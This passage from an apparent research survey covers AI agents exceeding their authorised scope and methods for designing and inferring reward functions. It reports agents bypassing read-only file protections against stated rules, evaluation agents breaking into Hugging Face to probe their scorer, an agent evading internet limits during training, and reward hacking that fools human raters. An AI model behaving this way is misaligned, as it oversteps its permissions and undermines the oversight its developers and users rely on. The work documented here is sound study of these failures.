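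Qu and colleagues conclude that when the prompt states the scope, agents stop inferring limits and match their actions to the text. The experiment supports only part of this conclusion. The statement clearly changed behaviour, but it also gave the agents information, and an agent that fully understood it would improve in the same way as one that only matched words. Without the statement, agents still stayed within bounds in roughly four out of five runs. They may have inferred some limits, or they may just have had no reason to touch the other files.

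The size of the effect is also uncertain. An explicit scope statement can make a large difference in some scenarios but very little on average. A larger set of 500 scenarios varied the prompt's style, the files and other features at the same time. In that set, GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of runs without a scope statement and 11.8% with an explicit one, a difference that chance could easily explain. MiniMax's rate was 21.1% in the small set but only 6.6% in another version of that set.

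Wording the same limit in different ways helps test whether agents respond to its meaning. ScopeBench stated each restriction once in a casual message and once in a formal document with headings, and the average violation rate was nearly the same. This suggests that the agents weren't just reacting to official-looking text. But Opus 4.8 violated the restrictions 11 percentage points more often with the casual version, and 30 tasks are too few to tell whether that difference was due to chance.

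Lim and Neo tested how a written rule affects whether agents bypass a limit they can already see. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and continued them with another model simulating the user and the computer. The agent then needed to change a file but found it was read-only. Without a rule, three models each got around the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. They may have taken the error for a fault to repair, so these rates don't prove that they knowingly ignored a limit. When the project's instructions said not to edit such files or change their permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never bypassed the protection, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions. In one of them, it called the rule "a hard constraint" and concluded, "I need to work around it."

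Kimi K3 must have found and understood the limit. The rule seems to have made clear to the other two models what the read-only error meant. Overall, the evidence suggests that agents often follow explicit limits but don't reliably infer limits that aren't stated, and that a model can understand a limit and still break it.

### Three events involving OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Caldwell and colleagues describe the incident as a search for the evaluation's answers, but METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. In both accounts, the agents acted far outside the evaluation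 to get information about it.

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. One can't compare this result with the benchmarks without knowing the tasks and the failure rates.

Shortly before that report, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that got around limits on its internet access during a training run on 20 September (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents over the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, September 2026). OpenAI said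 it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

### What training rewards contributed

Outcome rewards can favour an agent that oversteps its task over one that stops, but they may not explain every case. An agent that has learned to care about its score would also have a reason to study the scorer, as METR thinks the agents in the Hugging Face attack did. Knowing their motive wouldn't tell us whether rewards produced it or, if so, which ones. According to Lim and Neo, Moonshot AI itself suspects that training on long tasks made Kimi K3 too proactive, but this is speculation.

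None of the benchmarks varied the training reward, so they can't separate its influence from other causes. A model may also overstep because it doesn't notice a limit, or because the agent software prompts it to keep working. The software clearly matters. In the 500 scenarios that Qu and colleagues used, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent that more often asks before continuing. The model had the same training both times, so its training rewards can't explain that difference, though they may still explain why it oversteps at all. Testing this would require training copies of one model with different rewards and running them in the same software.

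## Designing, checking and inferring reward functions

Training copies of one agent with different rewards can also help a designer choose a reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this choice into a search problem, which later papers call the reward design problem. The designer supplies four things:

- a learning agent, including its algorithm and its limitations;
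- a set of candidate reward functions;
- a distribution of environments in which the agent should do well;
- a fitness function F, which scores the agent's whole history in an environment.

The agent learns from a candidate reward r in many sampled environments, and F scores each resulting history. The best reward is the one with the highest average fitness:

r\* = the r that maximises the expected value of F(history of the agent trained on r)

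The agent never learns from F directly. If F can be written as a reward function, an agent that could immediately find the best policy for any reward would do best with F as its reward. Singh and colleagues found that an agent that has to learn within a limited lifetime can do better with a different reward.

### When the best reward differs from the objective

Their first test world is a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rises by 1 for every step on which it isn't hungry, and it becomes hungry again one step after each meal. Drinking doesn't directly raise fitness, but the agent can't eat while thirsty, and after a drink it becomes thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 per step.

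Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigns one number to each combination of hunger and thirst. A Q-learning agent lived for 75,000 steps under each reward. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, and while hungry it loses an extra 0.04 per step if it is also thirsty. Every reward that beat the best purely fitness-based one had some penalty of this kind. The penalty probably helps because the agent learns at once that thirst is bad, without waiting for the value of a later meal to spread back to the water. But if the penalty is too large, the agent stays near the water and eats too seldom. Unlike a potential-based shaping reward, the penalty doesn't cancel out over an episode, so it can change which policy is best.

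In a second world, food is inside boxes that the agent has to open. In one version, no food appears during the first half of the agent's life, so the agent can't raise its fitness in that period. The best of about 54,000 rewards still favoured opening boxes. An agent trained with that reward was ready to eat as soon as food appeared, while an agent with a fitness-based reward first had to learn that opening boxes was useful.

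These results qualify Sutton and Barto's advice to reward only what the designer wants achieved. That advice keeps the reward tied to the objective, but a limited agent may come closer to the objective when rewarded for something else. Finding such a reward requires a reliable fitness function, though, and many training runs for each candidate. If the fitness function omits a requirement, the search does not select for rewards that lead the agent to meet it.

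### How people choose rewards

Designers usually develop reward functions by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had used this method for their most recent reward function. All the papers in an earlier survey of driving research, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), had also used it. That survey proposes eight simple checks for reward functions and applies them to 19 publications. It reports several common patterns of faulty design, although most of the publications had appeared in leading conferences or journals.

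Trial and error can produce a reward that works only with the algorithm the designer happened to use. To measure this, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards in a version of the food-and-water world with 200-step episodes. They ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent fed, changed one setting and ranked them again. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order both times, and 0 would mean no relation:

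| Change | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| discount factor from 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| discount factor from 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |

One reward gave −1 in every state except "fed and not thirsty", which earned 0.1. Agents trained on it spent roughly 87,000 to 102,000 of their 400,000 training steps fed with γ = 0.8, but only about 5,000 to 20,000 with γ = 0.99. Rankings of 107 rewards under different algorithms were also mostly unrelated. Some of this disorder may come from small random differences between rewards that perform almost equally well, but in the example above, changing γ had a large effect.

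This matters for research as well as applications. If a team tunes a reward to its own algorithm and then compares algorithms using that reward, the comparison favors its own.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour to train an agent for the same task. All had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research, though seven were undergraduates. They could choose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. A reward equal to the number of fed steps would have been enough, but 97% of participants added to it or changed it.

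With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards made the intended behaviour optimal. With food and water in opposite corners, only 47% did. One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, being hungry and thirsty was worst, and not being thirsty mattered more than not being hungry. The resulting reward was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
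| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

Under this reward the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking sounds sensible. A designer can find this fault without training an agent, by adding up the reward for two trajectories. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the agent reaches it without getting thirsty, and it eats ten times before thirst returns. The walk there earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, the meals earn at most 10, and the thirsty walk back earns −9. The trip takes 28 steps and earns at most 3.7, whereas 28 steps of drinking earn 8.4.

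Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants thought this way, rating how good each state was by itself. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. The agent that repeatedly picked up and put down its taxi passenger exploited the same oversight.

They also report that 68% of the participants they could assess (15 of 22) had fitted their reward too closely to one algorithm or its settings. This figure is less secure because it counts anyone who had tried and discarded a reward that beat their final one by 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes with at least one of three standard algorithms. That is only four steps per 200-step episode, and each participant had several chances to cross the threshold. Some cases were far above it, however, including a participant who discarded a reward that kept the agent fed for about 138,000 steps with one of these algorithms and submitted one that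 kept it fed for about 1,000. All of this evidence comes from one small task.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Some rewards worked for adjacent corners but failed for opposite ones, which suggests that a written reward is most reliable in the situations its designer had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) builds a method on this idea. The agent treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one and infers which intended rewards would have led a reasonably competent designer to write it.

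In their model, the reward for a trajectory is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let w be a possible set of intended weights and w̃ the weights the designer wrote. The probability of writing w̃ rises with how well the resulting behaviour serves w in the training environment:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × expected return under w of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training)

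The number β says how competent the designer is. At β = 0 every written reward is equally likely, and a large β makes serious mistakes very unlikely. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each intended reward:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w) × P(w)

where P(w) is its probability before anyone wrote a reward.

Suppose a robot can reach its target by a six-step dirt path or a four-step shortcut with two steps on grass. Each step carries a penalty of 1. The designer may also intend an extra penalty of 2 for each step on grass, and at first this is as likely as not. The designer wrote a reward function that sends the robot along the dirt path, but could instead have written one that sends it across the grass.

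If grass has the extra penalty, the dirt path is worth −6 and the shortcut −8. With β = 1, the probability that the designer writes a reward leading to the dirt path is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸), or about 0.88. If grass has no extra penalty, the shortcut is worth −4 and the probability falls to 0.12. The robot can therefore assign a probability of 0.88 to the designer wanting it to stay off the grass.

Now the robot meets lava, which the training environment didn't contain. The written reward gives lava no extra cost. But any other number would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the written 0 is no evidence about lava, and the robot is as uncertain about it as before. Suppose it considers an extra reward of −10, 0 or +10 for a lava step equally likely. It can take a route of three steps, one of them on lava, or a detour of seven steps on dirt:

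| Extra reward for lava | Route through lava | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −13 | −7 |
| 0 | −3 | −7 |
| +10 | +7 | −7 |
| average | −3 | −7 |
| worst case | −13 | −7 |

A robot that maximises average reward across the possible reward functions walks into the lava, because averaging discards the uncertainty it has just estimated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour around the lava. If the new terrain were gold instead, the robot would also avoid it. They suggest the robot should eventually ask the designer about such cases.

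The worst case also depends on which behaviour is scored as zero. If the robot measures every route relative to the one through lava, that route scores 0 in all three cases, while the detour scores 6, −4 or −14, so a cautious robot now goes through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the average behaviour in training worked best in their tests. In this example that behaviour includes no lava, so the robot takes the detour.

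They tested the method on grids in which 5% of the squares were lava. Robots using it entered lava less often than robots that maximised the written reward. It also helped when the robot had no feature for lava and had to work from 50 raw measurements per square. It was much less effective when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The method then had to fit a weighted sum of the raw measurements to behaviour planned from those labels, while also estimating how uncertain that sum was.

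The same inference can deal with a kind of reward hacking. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain throughout training, and the written reward used the first. In the new environment, some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A reward based on the second sensor would have worked equally well in training, so the cautious robot went to a target that registered as one on both sensors.

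Inverse reward design needs a set of possible rewards that includes a good approximation of the intended one, and it has to solve a planning problem for many of them. It also assumes that designers' mistakes are random and that large ones are rare. Booth and colleagues see their study as support for the method, because so many rewards worked in some layouts and failed in others. But the study also counts against the assumption about mistakes. Seventeen per cent of the rewards failed even in the easier layouts, and many participants made the same mistake of rating states one at a time, so a robot that trusted such a designer would confidently draw wrong conclusions.

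### What behaviour and comparisons leave open

With other methods, the designer doesn't write a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers one from recordings of good behaviour, but many rewards fit the same recordings. A reward of 0 everywhere fits any recording because it makes every policy optimal. Doubling all rewards or adding a potential-based shaping reward doesn't change the best policy.

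These ambiguities do little harm, apart from the all-zero reward, which is easy to exclude. The damaging ones concern situations the recordings don't cover. A good taxi driver never hits a wall, so recordings of that driver can't show whether the reward penalizes collisions themselves or only the steps they waste. These two rewards would lead to different driving only on a map where hitting a wall saved time.

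Comparisons can provide the missing information. A person looks at two trajectories, A and B, and says which is better. A common model of the answers is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(G(B) − G(A)))

where G is the return under the unknown reward. A computer then adjusts a reward model until these probabilities match the answers. If passengers consistently prefer a slow ride to a fast one with a collision, the reward model learns that collisions are bad in themselves.

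Some ambiguity remains. If two trajectories start in the same state and both end in termination, potential-based shaping changes their returns by the same amount. This leaves the difference G(B) − G(A) unchanged, so no number of such comparisons can reveal the shaping. This ambiguity is also harmless. The larger problem is that people can compare only a tiny fraction of all trajectories, and the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest.

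If the better answer in every pair from a language model is also the longer one, a reward model that scores only length predicts every comparison correctly. Training a language model on that score at first favours the better answers the model already produces, but later favours padded answers, which were not among those compared. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The true return rises and then falls, as Karwowski and colleagues described for proxies in general.

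The theorem of Skalse and colleagues on hackable rewards also applies to reward models, since they hardly ever rank all policies exactly as people would. More comparisons make a reward model more accurate on the kinds of behaviour people have compared, and collecting them from the policy's latest behaviour helps. They don't help if the people making them are fooled, as they were by the robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object.

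### Rewards written by language models

A language model can turn a verbal description into reward code. Eureka, published in 2023, is the best-known early system that does this. It gives a language model a description of the task and parts of the environment's code, and the model writes candidate reward functions. Eureka then uses a fitness score from the trained agents to improve the reward functions over several rounds. This is the search that Singh and colleagues proposed, except that a language model chooses the candidates and the search no longer goes through an exhaustive list.

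Fitness scores are often unavailable for the way a task should be done. A person may want a robot to deliver all the food parcels before any medical supplies and to avoid danger zones while carrying something. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, have a language model write two rewards for such instructions:

- The low-level reward r_L(s, o, a) depends on the state, the current subtask o and the action. It covers how the agent does a subtask, such as avoiding danger zones during a delivery.
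- The high-level reward r_H(o⁻, s, o) depends on the previous subtask o⁻, the state and the next subtask. It covers which subtask should follow which.

The agent adds the first to the pseudo-reward for finishing the subtask and the second to the ordinary reward it earns while an option runs.

Qian and colleagues prove that this pair can express more than a flat reward, which depends only on the state and the action. Suppose the agent can reach the same state after subtask 1 or subtask 2, and the user wants subtask 3 to follow subtask 1 and subtask 4 to follow subtask 2. A flat reward has the same inputs in both cases, so it can't favour different subtasks, but r_H can because it also receives the previous subtask. The argument for r_L is similar. If an agent should avoid a stool when fetching eggs but not when fetching apples, the same step past the stool needs a different reward in each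 case. Any flat reward is a special case of the pair.

The proof resembles the one about the ring of squares, where the reward couldn't depend on the direction the agent came from. The previous subtask acts as a small memory, so adding it to the state, or using a reward machine, would remove the same limitation here. A rule that depends on the last two subtasks would need more memory than r_H has, unless the state already records the earlier one.

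Qian and colleagues tested the method in three simulated worlds:

- In Rescue World, a robot delivers supplies. It should finish one type before starting the other, and avoid danger zones while carrying anything.
- In iTHOR, a household simulator, an agent takes apples and eggs to a sink. It should alternate between them and keep away from a stool when handling eggs.
- In Kitchen, an agent makes a salad and should chop the ingredients in a given order. It already knows how to do each subtask.

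The language model GPT-4o wrote 24 candidate rewards for each setting. Software discarded code that didn't run or used variables it wasn't allowed to use, and training then eliminated candidates with which the agent failed the task. Among the rest, the share of agents that followed all the instructions perfectly was:

| World | No added reward | Flat reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 0% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
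| iTHOR | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen | 0% | 10.0% | 92.9% |

These percentages come from few candidates. The 69.2%, for example, corresponds to 9 of 13.

The two-level version has two advantages over a flat reward. In Rescue World and iTHOR, a flat reward can't express the instruction about order, and even flat rewards written by experts never produced full compliance. In Kitchen, the state shows what the agent has already chopped, so a flat reward is enough in principle. Expert-written flat rewards worked every time there, but only one of the language model's did. To write a flat reward, the model had to work out from coordinates whether the agent was chopping an onion, while in the two-level version it could name the subtask.

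A badly written reward can be worse than none. In iTHOR, agents trained with flat rewards broke the rule about the stool more often than agents with no added reward. The code penalised being near the stool only when the agent picked something up or put it down, not on the way.

People who didn't know how the agents had been trained also rated videos of them, on a scale from 1 to 5. Qian and colleagues recruited 40 participants and kept the data of 30 who passed attention checks, 15 for each of two worlds:

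| Instruction | Flat reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue World, order of supplies | 2.42 | 4.76 |
| Rescue World, overall | 3.46 | 4.64 |
| Kitchen, chopping order | 1.70 | 4.47 |

Both methods received similar ratings for avoiding danger zones. This fits the theory, because the state already includes whether the robot is carrying something.

Participants judged whether agents followed instructions written by the researchers, so the study doesn't show how well people can describe their own goals. Participants also saw only agents that had completed the task. All the worlds were simulated, and the designer had already defined the subtasks. If the flat reward had also received the previous and current subtasks, the comparison would have separated the benefit of two levels from the benefit of the extra information.

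### Which faults each method can catch

MONA changes which later rewards training credits to an action, whereas the methods here try to find a better reward. Each relies on a different source of information about what the designer wants:

| Method | What it relies on | Fault it can catch | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| search by fitness | a fitness score and many training runs | a reward that trains this agent badly | anything the fitness score leaves out |
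| adding up returns by hand | trajectories that people can easily rank | profitable loops or standing still | trajectories nobody thought of |
| inverse reward design | knowledge of the training environments | a missing penalty for something new | a mistake that already affects training |
| comparisons | people who can judge the outcome | a requirement that is hard to write down | behaviour that fools people or that they never see |
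| two-level rewards from language | clear instructions and known subtasks | an order or context that a flat reward can't express | misread instructions that still let the agent finish |

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) surveys a similar range of methods and concludes that none is universal, so designers have to choose according to the application. They can also combine methods. For example, a team could have a language model write the reward function, compute the returns of a few obvious trajectories, and then ask people to compare what the trained agents do.

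Any such check has to use something other than the reward under test. Booth and colleagues note that researchers often use the same function to train an agent and to measure its success, and by that measure the drinking agent would look best. Even a separate fitness score becomes less independent once a search has tried thousands of rewards against it, because the winning reward may have scored well due to a flaw in the measure. The designer then needs new environments, or people who haven't yet seen the agent, to find out whether it behaves as intended.
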